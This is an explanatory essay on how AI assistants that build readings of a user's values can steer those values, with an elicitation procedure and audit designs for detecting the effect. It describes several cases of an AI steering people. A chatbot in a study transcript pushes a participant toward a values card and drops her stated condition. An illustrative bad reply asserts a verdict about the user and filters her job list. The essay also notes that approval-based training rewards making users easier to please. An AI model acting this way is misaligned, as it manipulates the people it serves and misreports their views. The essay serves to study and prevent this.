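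|---|---|---|---|
| The 5 she gave in January | Content | One answer from before the assistant spoke | Hardly at all, but the target can't correct a mistake |
| Whatever she says now | Rule | Her latest answer | Through everything the assistant has told her |
| What she would value without the assistant | Rule | How a year that never happened would have gone | Through the evidence behind the prediction |
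| What an idealised Ana would value | Rule | Her present values and how reflection would change them | Through the reading it starts from |
| A weighted sum over her selves | Rule | The values of several selves | By creating selves who are easy to please |
| Well-being within Kanwal and Tran's constraints | Rule | Her preferences, her beliefs and a baseline | Through her final verdict and the assistant's confidence |
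| Include both contract and salaried work in every job list | Rule | What she asked for | Hardly at all |

The last rule is secure because an outsider can check it by looking at the list, without any view about what Ana values. But it is very limited, because it doesn't settle which of two good jobs the assistant should mention first, or whether it should suggest the weeks with her friend. An assistant that followed only rules like this would be little better than a search engine.

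A builder can avoid this by separating what the assistant acts on from what counts as success. The assistant can use its latest reading to decide what to suggest, which will make it more helpful. But whether it has served Ana well should depend on things it couldn't easily have influenced, such as the answers she gave before it spoke, the accuracy of what it told her and the options it left open. The first version of policy B would fail this test even though Ana ended the year at 9. The version with the freelancing friend could pass, because Ana agreed to the experiment beforehand, learned something true and could still have chosen contract work afterwards.

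Ana may want to change the rule itself, and she should be able to. She might decide that seeing contract work on every list only makes her anxious, and ask the assistant to leave it out. If the assistant has spent a year telling her that she is a cautious person, it is partly responsible for that request. Refusing would still be disrespectful, because it is her list. A reasonable compromise is to do as she asks, record the old rule and why she changed it, and let her restore it with one click.

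## Presenting a reading and acting on it without steering the person

An assistant may use its latest reading of Ana to choose what to suggest, so its builder must decide what the assistant asks her, what it shows her and what it does without asking. Eight steps cover most of these choices. Some evidence or argument supports each one, but the full procedure is untested.

### Step 1: record Ana's own answer first

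The assistant should ask Ana how she would trade security against independence before it tells her its own reading, and store her answer with the date. Otherwise, its reading could have shaped every answer she gives.

Ideally, the AI should ask before they discuss the decision. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 200 adults. In each of three rounds, participants read about a dilemma, wrote advice and filled in a values questionnaire. In the second round, some first talked the dilemma through with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while the others read a fixed AI-written response. The conversations temporarily shifted people's value priorities towards a personal focus, even though the chatbots were only meant to help them think about the advice.

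Asking Ana can also influence her, since she may make up her mind as she answers and then feel bound by what she said. A questionnaire can also force her to give an answer she doesn't have. P14, a participant Yun and colleagues interviewed, thought the model did best on the questions he had found most ambiguous, where his real answer was "it depends". So Ana should be able to reply "it depends" or "I haven't decided".

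### Asking Ana or watching what she chooses

Ana could first answer by describing what she wants or by making a few choices between concrete options. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two methods in a study of 267 US adults. Each person chose between 13 pairs of lotteries, wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf, and then chose between 13 new pairs. Ellis and Huang had Claude Opus 4.5 predict the later choices from different information about each person.

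| What the AI had to go on | Later choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| A description that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Two informative choices, such as choices between lotteries with similar average payouts, predicted about as well as the written instructions. Easy choices added little, presumably because most people make them the same way.

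For Ana, this suggests asking about one or two difficult trade-offs instead of asking her to describe herself. The assistant could ask whether she would take a contract that paid a fifth more than her salary but had no pension. It should also state the odds, as the lotteries did. If the question specifies a 70% chance of steady work, her answer will depend less on her private guess about clients, and that guess may have been why she turned down the real contract.

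The experiment doesn't show that choices are a better guide to values than written instructions. Their advantage was three percentage points, and the task was to predict more choices of the same kind. Ellis and Huang leave open what to do when people say one thing and choose another, for instance because they give in to temptation or want to look good. Their participants also chose from lists that no AI had filtered, whereas Ana's picks from her assistant's shortlist partly reflect what the assistant put on it.

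Letting Ana choose the method might not help. Among participants for whom one method predicted better than the other, only 56% picked the better one, which could have been luck. The builder also needs a rule for when Ana's choices and instructions conflict. When the AI had both and they led to different predictions, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 followed them 49% of the time. Without a rule, replacing one model with another could change which evidence about Ana the system follows. A cautious rule would mark her ranking as possibly unsettled and have the system ask her about the conflict.

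### Step 2: treat silence as missing evidence

If Ana has never mentioned independence, the assistant can record a low score, assume she is like most people, or leave the entry blank. A low score repeats the mistake made with P6, who had simply never talked about his country's security. Assuming she is typical will misdescribe her if she isn't.

Silence is evidence only if people with different values would differ in how often they stay silent. Suppose that 90% of people who put independence first would never mention it in a chat about mortgages, and neither would 95% of people who put security first. If the assistant began by giving each ranking a 50% chance, one chat in which Ana doesn't mention independence should lower the chance that she puts it first to about 49%. But a program that treated forty such chats as independent evidence would lower it to about 10%, even though the chats aren't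 independent, because they are all about the same mortgage.

*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), which analyses Reddit posts about an AI agent called OpenClaw, has a useful rule. Its coding instructions require leaving a value blank when the evidence is insufficient, but only after a second look through the whole post for implicit evidence, because people can reveal a value while talking about something else. In the study by Yun and colleagues, P3 never discussed national security, but the model scored him 5 on it, as he had scored himself, based on his strategy games, his reading about AI risk and his plans for law school.

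Blank entries make an assistant less helpful at first, because it has to ask about things it could have guessed, and some of those guesses would have been right.

### Step 3: show the passages behind the reading

The instructions in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* also require a verbatim excerpt to support each value, and they forbid combining unrelated evidence. An assistant that followed them could show Ana the message its reading came from, and she could say she had been joking. But the ban on combining evidence would have ruled out the reading of P3, which he found impressively precise. A builder could allow such readings if the assistant lists every piece of evidence and labels the conclusion as more speculative.

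Passages can also persuade Ana more than they should. After a year of chats, the assistant could probably find three messages to support almost any reading, so it should say how many messages it searched and include the one that fits its reading worst. The model in the study by Yun and colleagues wrote its explanations in the person's voice. The assistant should instead present its explanation as its own guess, because "I just don't think about it" is harder to argue with than "you haven't mentioned it to me".

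### Step 4: offer rival readings

When two readings fit about equally well, the assistant should offer both, along with the option of rejecting them. The readings may differ over what a word means. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who says they are interested in healthy living. The assistant might ask whether this person wants energy and enjoyment from physical activity or better test results. Similarly, Ana might use "independence" to mean having no debts or choosing her own hours.

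If the assistant shows Ana a short list of readings, she may pick the closest one and stop thinking. The assistant should include only readings that explain the decisions she has made, and vary their order across users.

### Step 5: let Ana reject or rewrite the reading before explaining it

Ana should be able to delete or reword a reading without having to defend herself. In the Swedish experiments, giving reasons for a false answer seemed to make people hold it longer. If the assistant asks why security matters so much to her, she has to start giving reasons for its guess. It can ask about her own version once she has written one.

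Waiting to ask a person for her reasons has drawbacks. Reasons are informative, and someone who tries to explain an answer sometimes notices that it is wrong. A quick "yes" without reasons may also mean very little. The assistant can therefore ask for an example before it shows its reading, because at that point she can only be explaining her own view.

### An early worked method: Moral Graph Elicitation

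Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tested an interview method in which an AI drafts a statement of someone's value and the person revises it. They wanted to collect values to guide an AI model's answers to contentious questions, such as what to tell a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. This purpose differs from keeping a private profile of one user, but the interview raises the same problems.

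They define a value as a set of things someone attends to when making a certain kind of choice, where attending to them is part of living well and not only a means to an end. Someone choosing a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend might check that it is open, which is merely practical, and that it suits an intimate conversation, which reflects a value. The definition also separates people who use the same word differently. When trying to be honest, one person attends to the limits of the evidence, another to how a listener might misunderstand, and a third to whether the words feel true.

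In the first stage of the procedure, a chatbot based on GPT-4 asks participants how ChatGPT should respond to the question. It then asks about choices they have made, people they admire, or the good that a rule they mentioned is meant to protect. It drafts a *values card* from their answers, with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. Participants can edit the card until they are satisfied. In the second stage, they read three AI-written stories in which someone moves from one value to another, and judge whether that person has become wiser. The system links two values when most people agree that one is wiser in a given context. The cards and links form a *moral graph*.

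In a trial with 500 people chosen to represent the United States by age, sex and politics, 97% arrived at a card. The median participant took 15 minutes. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 links. About 89% felt well represented by the process, and a similar share thought their value was placed fairly on the graph. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, an earlier report on the trial, adds that 71% said the process had clarified their thinking.

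These figures are good evidence that people found the process usable and the cards acceptable. They can't show that the cards described what people valued before the interview, because the interview may have helped to produce the agreement. When a new card in the trial closely matched an existing one, the system showed the participant the existing card instead, and 95% of these participants felt that the merged card represented them well. They may have shared a value with someone else, but it's also possible that people will accept any reasonable card on roughly the right subject. Showing some participants a card that didn't match their answers would help to separate these explanations.

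A transcript that Klingefjord and colleagues published shows how a person can come to agree with a chatbot's reading of her values. A Christian participant said that abortion was murder, and later described how scared and worried she had been when she thought she was pregnant. The chatbot asked whether consulting the Bible made her feel more confident and more aligned with her values. She said yes, in nearly the same words. The chatbot then drafted a card called "Religious Adherence", which mentioned feelings of loyalty and blessing that she had never brought up.

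She agreed with the card, but only for Christians, because she could not encourage people to follow other religions. The chatbot assured her that the card concerned ChatGPT's interactions with her specifically, although the project was collecting values to guide a model that other people would also use. When it asked again whether she was satisfied, she said no. After another reassurance, she said yes, "but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked her for submitting her value. Nothing in the transcript suggests that the chatbot added her condition to the card. An assistant that followed the fifth step would have rewritten the card after her first objection.

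The second stage may also steer people, because its prompts were designed to make each move look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. Giving some participants the same story in reverse would help measure this. Ana's assistant should probably avoid such stories, since one about a woman who outgrew her wish for independence would be hard to tell apart from advice.

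The Meaning Alignment Institute warned in its 2023 report that participants had judged only the process and had never used a model trained on the graph. In *Wise AI*, Klingefjord proposed training an open model and having crowd workers evaluate it, but the project's closing note gives no results. The institute's posts since then have covered the character of AI models, economic institutions, and aligning AI and institutions together.

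*Full-Stack Alignment*, by Edelman and colleagues (again including Klingefjord and Lowe), describes much the same danger that the transcript illustrates. They warn that systems that record values as free text can mistake their own suggestions for the user's values, and that a user's satisfaction may reflect either good listening or subtle manipulation. They hope that structured formats such as values cards will make values easier to inspect and contest. But the "Religious Adherence" card had the structure they recommend, so the format can't have been the only problem. The paper lists as an open question how to distinguish moral help from subtle manipulation.

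### Step 6: date readings and let them lapse

Each reading should have a date and an expiry date. The assistant might stop using a reading after six months unless new evidence supports it, and that evidence should come from somewhere other than the assistant's own shortlists. This helps more than a fast learning rate, because an assistant that updates quickly on evidence filtered by its own shortlists will repeat its mistake with more confidence.

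The assistant should keep Ana's own answers longer than its guesses about her. Even when an answer is too old to act on, the assistant should keep it as a record of what she said and when. If she rejects a guess, the assistant should keep the rejection longer than the guess, so that it doesn't infer the same thing again from the next mortgage chat.

Expiry will annoy people whose values are stable. Someone who has been religious for forty years shouldn't have to confirm it every six months, and repeated questions could make her feel that the assistant doubts her. She should be able to mark an answer as permanent and still change it later.

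### Step 7: keep actions reversible where the reading is uncertain

How sure the assistant needs to be depends on what a mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that its reading is right, *b* the benefit of acting on a correct reading, and *c* the cost of acting on a wrong one. Acting without asking is worthwhile on average if *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, which means that

*p* > *c*/(*b* + *c*).

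If the assistant only reorders a job list, a correct reading may help Ana about as much as a wrong one would hurt her, so being 50% sure is enough. If it declines a contract on her behalf, a mistake might hurt her 99 times as much as being spared the email would help her, so it would need to be 99% sure. It should estimate *p*, the probability that its reading is right, from evidence it hasn't influenced. If her ranking is unsettled, there is no *p* to estimate, and it should keep both options open.

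Doing nothing can also be irreversible. If the assistant waits for Ana to clarify her values and an application deadline passes, it has made a choice for her. It should instead tell her about the deadline before it passes and leave the question about her values for later.

### Step 8: do not reward approval that the assistant can produce by changing Ana

If a company trained its assistant on whether users accept its readings, pick jobs from its lists or give it a thumbs-up, it would also be rewarding the assistant for making Ana easier to please.

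The company could instead ask volunteers for their answers before they talk to the assistant, hide those answers from it, and score its reading before the volunteers see it, so that nothing it says afterwards can change the score. The company can also reward things an outsider can check, such as whether the quotations are accurate and whether the list includes both kinds of work.

This gives the company much less data than thumbs-up buttons would, and the volunteers' own answers will contain mistakes. Approval is still useful for narrower questions, such as whether an explanation of fixed-rate mortgages was clear.

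### A bad and a good message to Ana

Suppose Ana has asked for job openings. A bad reply might be:

> It's clear from our chats that security matters more to you than independence. You fixed your mortgage rate, you've been making early repayments and you turned down that freelance contract. You hardly ever mention independence! I've picked five salaried jobs with excellent pensions. Why does security matter so much to you?

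A better one would be:

> Here are ten openings, five salaried and five contract. I'm not sure how you'd weigh a steady income against working for yourself, because we've mostly talked about your mortgage and pension. You turned down a contract in March. That might mean you prefer a steady income, that you'd like to freelance but didn't expect enough clients, or something else. You can correct this, read the messages I'm relying on, or ignore the question. I won't use either guess to hide jobs, and I'll drop both in September unless you ask me to keep them.

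| Difference | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The good message starts with the jobs | Ana gets what she asked for even if she ignores the question |
| It says what the chats were mostly about | She can see why independence rarely came up |
| It gives two explanations of the refusal and allows for others | She doesn't have to argue against a verdict |
| It lets her see the messages | She can check the evidence, including anything that doesn't fit |
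| It invites a correction and doesn't ask for reasons | She isn't drawn into defending the assistant's guess |
| It includes contract work | Her next choice can count against the security reading |
| It gives the guesses an end date | An early mistake won't stay in her profile for years |

The good message leaves out the 5 that Ana gave for independence in January. Reminding her of it could counteract months of talk about security, but it could also pressure her to stick to an answer she has outgrown. The assistant could show her the 5 after she replies, when it may help her notice a change.

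### What the procedure costs

If Ana spent 15 minutes answering questions about each of the 19 values in the questionnaire that Yun and colleagues used, the interviews would take nearly five hours. The assistant should therefore ask only when its readings would lead to different actions, as they do for contract work but not for paying off her mortgage. Most of the other steps can run in the background, although builders will still have to pay for the storage and checks and accept a less profitable training signal.

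A more serious drawback is timidity. Suppose Ana says in six conversations that she'll go freelance by the spring, then turns down four good contracts. A friend might tell her that she doesn't seem to want to leave her job. An assistant that answers every question about her with two balanced possibilities would withhold an observation that could save her years. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Model Integrity and Character* warns that a vague ideal of helpfulness can excuse avoiding hard truths. It approves of the more detailed account of honesty in Claude's constitution, which says Claude should volunteer information that a user would probably want.

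The assistant can describe what happened bluntly while interpreting it more cautiously. For example, it can tell Ana that she has turned down four contracts since saying she wanted to freelance, and then ask what got in the way. When the evidence strongly favors one reading, inventing an equally plausible alternative would be misleading. If her January answer, the choices she made without the assistant, and her replies to differently worded questions all suggest that she wants security, the assistant should say so. If she asks directly what it thinks she wants, it should give its best guess and explain the evidence for it.

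## Checking whether an assistant has changed its user's values

Suppose Ana's assistant gives her a 2 for independence in January, when she gives herself a 5. In December the assistant still gives her a 2, but Ana now gives herself a 3. A company that tracks the gap between the assistant's readings and users' own answers will see the gap shrink from three points to one. The assistant can't have narrowed it by learning about Ana, because its reading didn't change.

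### Agreement, accuracy and help

A fair test of a prediction compares it with something the prediction did not help produce. Kim (2026), in *Can an AI Evaluate a Mind It Has Already Helped Change?*, argues that readings of people's minds can fail this condition once an AI system uses them. Kim mainly discusses emotions. If a system infers that someone is anxious and she later agrees, it may have detected her anxiety, made her anxious, or led her to adopt its description without feeling any different. Ana could likewise have picked up the word "security" from her assistant while wanting to freelance as much as ever.

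Falling agreement is just as hard to interpret. In one of Kim's examples, a system correctly predicts that someone will withdraw from other people, then helps her so well that she doesn't, which makes the prediction look wrong. A system that steered her away from unfamiliar activities might make her withdraw and so appear to have predicted correctly.

Medicine has the same problem. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying patients because of its side effects. The hospital predicts survival from how fast a tumour grows, and stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours because they have the worst prospects. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. Suppose 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours survive six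 months with or without treatment, while 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours survive with treatment and 20% without. Withholding treatment from the second group widens the survival gap from 20 points to 40, so the model distinguishes survivors from non-survivors better than before because more patients with fast-growing tumours die.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in the simple setting they analyse, if a model's predicted probabilities are correct both before and after doctors start using it to choose treatments, then using it has not changed any patient's chances. If it had led doctors to change a treatment in a way that affected those chances, the old probabilities would have become wrong.

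An auditor should therefore measure prediction and help separately. Prediction is how well a reading matches answers it couldn't have influenced. Help is how much better people fare with the assistant than without it, judged by something other than whether they agree with the assistant. In Ana's case, the auditor might check whether she knew what freelancers earn before she turned down a contract.

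### A test with a comparison group

The following test can show whether readings change what people say they value:

1. Before the assistant offers or acts on any reading, users answer questions about difficult trade-offs. The assistant then forms its readings without seeing these answers, and the company stores a sealed copy.
2. The company randomly chooses which users get their reading. The others use the same assistant, but it neither tells them the reading nor acts on it.
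3. Some time later, researchers measure both groups in the same way, with different questions and without the assistant present.
4. The researchers measure everyone again after several weeks, and preferably after several months.

The comparison group has to use the assistant too, because using one can change people even if it knows nothing about them. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind experiment, 992 people discussed their relationships with a chatbot for five days. Over the five days they felt closer to the chatbot and found it more useful, at about the same rate whether or not it personalised its answers. Without a group using the unpersonalised chatbot, the researchers might have attributed both changes to personalisation.

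The assistants being compared should also differ only in what they do with their reading of the user's values. In the same experiment, users of a chatbot with memory were less willing to take its advice after the first session than users of an ordinary chatbot, even though it had no earlier sessions to draw on yet. The researchers suspect this was because only the chatbot with memory had been instructed to personalise.

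If researchers repeat the first questionnaire, people might remember their answers or have learned which words to use. Researchers could instead ask them to choose between job offers that the assistant had no part in selecting. Different measures can give different results. In the experiment by Teng and colleagues, the chatbot that argued about moral cases changed both how immoral the acts seemed to people and how severely they wanted to punish the wrongdoers. Two weeks later, the effect on judgements of immorality remained, but the effect on punishment had vanished across all the cases taken together. Teng and colleagues think the effects differed because they had told the chatbot to change only the judgements of immorality.

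A researcher who measures only once could find either a clear effect or none, depending on the timing. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, the shift towards personal concerns was 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale just after the conversations, but it had almost disappeared by the next task, which people did without AI. A brief shift can still matter if Ana answers a client during it. People's opinions of the chatbots did not predict whose priorities had shifted, so a satisfaction survey can't replace the test.

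Even the first questionnaire may change people. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* reports that earlier reviews consistently found small effects from merely asking people about their behaviour. *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement* (French, Miles and colleagues, 2021) recommends taking the same measurements in every group and warns against measurements that resemble the thing under test. A pedometer, for example, is a poor way to test an exercise programme, because counting steps makes people walk more. Asking Ana to weigh security against independence poses a similar problem, because a good assistant would do much the same, and the question alone might settle how she ranks them.

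If there is a serious worry that the first questionnaire itself affects the results, researchers can use a *Solomon four-group design*, which also randomises who answers that questionnaire. If the reading has about the same effect on people who weren't given the questionnaire, the questionnaire probably didn't cause the effect. French and colleagues reserve this design for trials with several warning signs, because it needs many more people.

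### An invented result

Suppose both groups start with an average of 5.0 for independence, and the assistant's readings average 2.0.

| Group | First answer | Later answer | Change | Distance from the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the reading | 5.0 | 4.4 | −0.6 | 3.0, then 2.4 |
| Did not see it | 5.0 | 4.9 | −0.1 | 3.0, then 2.9 |

The effect of the reading is the difference between the two changes:

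(4.4 − 5.0) − (4.9 − 5.0) = −0.6 − (−0.1) = −0.5.

A simple before-and-after comparison would have given −0.6, which includes a change of 0.1 that would have happened anyway. Among users who saw the reading, disagreement with the assistant fell by a fifth, although the assistant was no more accurate than before. Users who never saw the reading are a better test of its accuracy because it couldn't have influenced them, and for them it was still 2.9 points off. The result also gives an estimate of about 0.17 (0.5/3) for *e*, the share of a reading's error that people adopt. The models of where the loop settles use this estimate.

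The −0.5 is an average, so larger movements in opposite directions could have partly cancelled out. It also doesn't show whether the readings misled people or helped them notice something true.

Detecting small effects requires large groups. *Tailored to you* aimed for about 380 people per group, to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. The number needed grows with the inverse square of the effect, so detecting a difference of 0.1 would take about nine times as many, or 3,400 per group. A company with millions of users can manage that. It should also check who drops out. If the users most annoyed by a reading stop using the assistant, a study of those who remain will overestimate how easily users are persuaded. About 10% dropped out of the DeepMind experiment, at similar rates in all three groups.

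Telling users a reading may affect them differently from acting on it, so Kim suggests separating the two. A fuller test would have four groups, in which the assistant tells users the reading, acts on it, does both or does neither. Users whose assistant acts on the reading without telling them would get something close to the undisclosed shortlist that hid contract work from Ana. They should therefore agree beforehand to a trial in which the order of their lists may vary, and the assistant should only reorder jobs, not remove them.

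### Whether researchers may give people false readings

In the test above, people who move towards a sincere reading may have recognised themselves in it. Researchers could fix this weakness by making up a reading, such as telling randomly chosen people that they value security when nothing suggests it. Self-discovery would then be a poor explanation for any movement towards that reading.

But giving people a false reading of their values might change those values. In the Swedish experiments, some of the false answers that people accepted were still affecting their opinions a week later. Researchers usually address this worry with a debriefing, in which they explain the deception and let people withdraw their data. Withdrawing data doesn't undo a change of mind, though, and someone might act on the false reading before the debriefing, for example by leaving her job. This makes the deception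 hard to justify, particularly when honest designs can answer most of the question.

A test can avoid deceiving users by relying on the mistakes the assistant ordinarily makes. The assistant presents every reading as a guess, and raters who don't know what each user saw later judge how well that user's messages supported the reading. If users moved as far towards badly supported readings as towards well-supported ones, the assistant was probably persuading them more than informing them. Randomising which of two equally good readings comes first would also test the assistant's influence without deception. Users in the comparison group can get their readings after the test.

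Researchers can also vary how much true information they give. In *Feedback of Information as a Determinant of Value Change* (McLellan, 1974), 300 students ranked a list of values. Three weeks later, McLellan randomly assigned them to a comparison group or one of four procedures, and they ranked the values again four weeks after that. The procedures used up to three kinds of information: the student's own rankings, other students' rankings, and the experimenter's interpretation of what the rankings revealed. The two procedures that left out either the other students' rankings or the interpretation did not significantly change how highly students ranked freedom or equality. This suggests that a score alone may influence Ana less than a score with a comparison to other users and an interpretation of what it means.

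McLellan built on work by the psychologist Milton Rokeach, who used all three ingredients, retested students for up to 17 months and observed some of their behaviour for up to 21. Unlike the comparison group, these students came to rank freedom and equality higher. They were also more likely to do things like join the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, which is better evidence than another questionnaire. Rokeach measured values, not just opinions about particular cases, and his results make lasting change more plausible. But the experimenter's interpretation was meant to make students dissatisfied with their rankings, and it suggested that people who ranked equality low cared only about their own freedom. An assistant trying to describe Ana would not normally put that much pressure on her.

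### How much people change when nobody tries to change them

A comparison group shows how much users change on average, but an auditor looking at Ana alone also needs to know how often people change their answers for no particular reason. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Moral Change or Noise?* by asking people which of two patients should get a kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including the years of life the transplant would add, the number of dependent children and past violent crimes. People took part in up to five sessions, typically about two days apart, and judged 60 pairs of patients in each. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the patients and facts in a new order so that people wouldn't recognise them.

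The main results cover the 404 people who completed at least three valid sessions. On average, they changed their answer to a repeated pair about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They changed their answers more often when some facts favoured one patient and some favoured the other than when nearly all the facts favoured the same patient.

Keswani and colleagues tried to separate changed judgement from fatigue or inattention. They threw out sessions in which someone gave a kidney to a patient whose body was certain to reject it. They also used a statistical model to estimate how much weight each person gave to each fact in each session. If someone's answers vary but these weights stay about the same, she is probably unsure about close cases. If the weights change too, she may have changed her mind, although erratic answers can also shift the estimates. People who took longer to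 answer were, if anything, slightly less consistent, which one would not expect if carelessness explained all the inconsistency.

The attempt only partly succeeded. Many of the more consistent people relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and that researchers also need people's reasons. In a test of Ana's assistant, researchers should ask for reasons only after the last measurement, since explaining an answer may make a person more committed to it.

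Comparing how often people change their answers within a session and between sessions would also help. If they change 12% within a session and 15% between sessions, most of the changes are probably noise, because few people revise their moral views in twenty minutes.

A fall in a model's accuracy is weak evidence that an assistant has changed its user's values, because accuracy can also fall when a person's choices are unstable. Models trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 least stable of Keswani's participants than for the 147 most stable. For the least stable participants, the models usually got worse over time, although no assistant was influencing anyone.

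Unusually high agreement is more suspicious. If Ana gives her usual answer to a question 90% of the time, no fixed prediction can match her more than 90% of the time in the long run. If she matches the assistant's reading 98% of the time after seeing it, either she has made up her mind or she is deferring to the assistant.

### Why training metrics can miss the problem

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that a company's ordinary training statistics would reveal any trouble. Companies often train chatbots on people's choices between pairs of answers. They use these choices to build a *reward model*, which scores new answers by how much people would probably like them.

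Wu asked 50 people to choose the better answer in 20 such pairs. Four times per person, Wu used the next page to show them the answer they had rejected, labelled as their choice, and asked them to justify it. In 91% of the 200 swaps, people didn't say that the answer wasn't theirs. That figure overstates how often people adopted the swapped answer. Their reasons fitted the swapped answer in 21% of cases but still fitted the original in about 35%, and most of the rest were too vague to tell.

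Nobody swaps the answers in ordinary data collection, so the 91% is not an estimate of how many labels in real training data are wrong. To find out what wrong labels would do, Wu reversed some of the labels in an existing dataset and trained two reward models on it. The strength of the signal (the average difference in score between preferred and rejected answers) halved when 16.3% of the labels were wrong for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. But the smaller model's accuracy at picking the preferred answer fell by only 0.9, 2.5 and 4.5 percentage points when 10%, 20% and 30% of the labels were wrong.

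A little algebra explains the difference. Suppose a fraction *p* of people prefer answer A to answer B, and a fraction *s* of the labels are reversed at random. The share of labels favouring A becomes

*p*′ = (1 − *s*)*p* + *s*(1 − *p*), so *p*′ − ½ = (1 − 2*s*)(*p* − ½).

As long as *s* is below one half, A stays ahead. If *p* is 0.8 and *s* is 0.3, A's share falls to 0.62. A model that learns this share still picks A, so its accuracy doesn't fall, but it learns a score difference of 0.49 instead of the correct ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is 1.39.

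Wu then had the reward models choose the best of up to 64 answers. When half the labels were reversed, the chosen answers scored no better than random ones under a model trained on the original labels. The corrupted model's own scores still rose with the number of answers available, so a company tracking only those scores would have seen steady improvement. Wrong labels also did far more damage when Wu put them on close calls than on clear ones. This is a concern for an assistant that influences unsettled rankings, because those rankings are close calls.

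The loop would be harder to detect than Wu's random errors. Wu tested the models on labels that nobody had reversed. If a company trained on Ana's choices in February and tested on her choices in March, both sets would come from the same filtered shortlists. The loop also pushes her choices in a consistent direction, which makes them easier to predict, so accuracy could rise as the loop's influence grows. In Wu's experiment, statistical tests detected the errors even when only 10% of labels were wrong, but they required several trained models or a reference model known to be clean. For an assistant, the closest equivalent to a clean reference is a set of answers from people it hasn't influenced.

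Another language model can't substitute for those answers. Wu told 15 older models that they had chosen the answer they had rejected, and nine of them almost always objected. When Wu reported their choice correctly but urged them to reconsider, the typical model gave in about 91% of the time.

### Signs of trouble

Some warning signs are visible in a company's records before anyone runs a full test. Each has an innocent explanation as well.

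| What the auditor sees | How the loop could cause it | What else could cause it | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' answers move towards their readings | Users adopt the readings | They recognise something true, or extreme answers drift back towards the middle | Whether users who never saw a reading moved as much |
| Users agree with the assistant more often than with their own repeated answers | They defer to it | They have made up their minds | Whether they answer the same way elsewhere, in other words |
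| Users stop correcting the assistant | They have given up or come to believe it | Its readings have improved | How well sealed readings match new users' first answers |
| Users describe themselves in the assistant's words | They have taken over its account of them | It found a better word for what they already meant | Whether their choices have changed too |
| Users' choices become more alike from month to month | The assistant's lists leave out the alternatives | They have found what they like | What they choose when the alternatives return |
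| Predictions get worse | Users react against their readings | The assistant helped them, their lives changed, or their answers were never stable | Whether predictions also got worse for users without readings |
| The average stays put but answers spread out | Readings push users in opposite directions | Chance, or a confusing question | Whether answers spread out as much in the comparison group |

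An auditor shouldn't rely on users becoming more alike as a sign that an assistant has changed their values. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, the conversations pushed people in a common direction, and the advice they wrote kept words and ideas from the chats, but neither their values nor their advice became detectably more alike.

Several of these checks need users who have never had a reading, and a company can't create that group once every user has had one. It should ask for volunteers before launch and randomly choose some of them to go without readings for a year or more. Those users may miss some useful suggestions, so they should be free to leave the group, and the company should record when they do.
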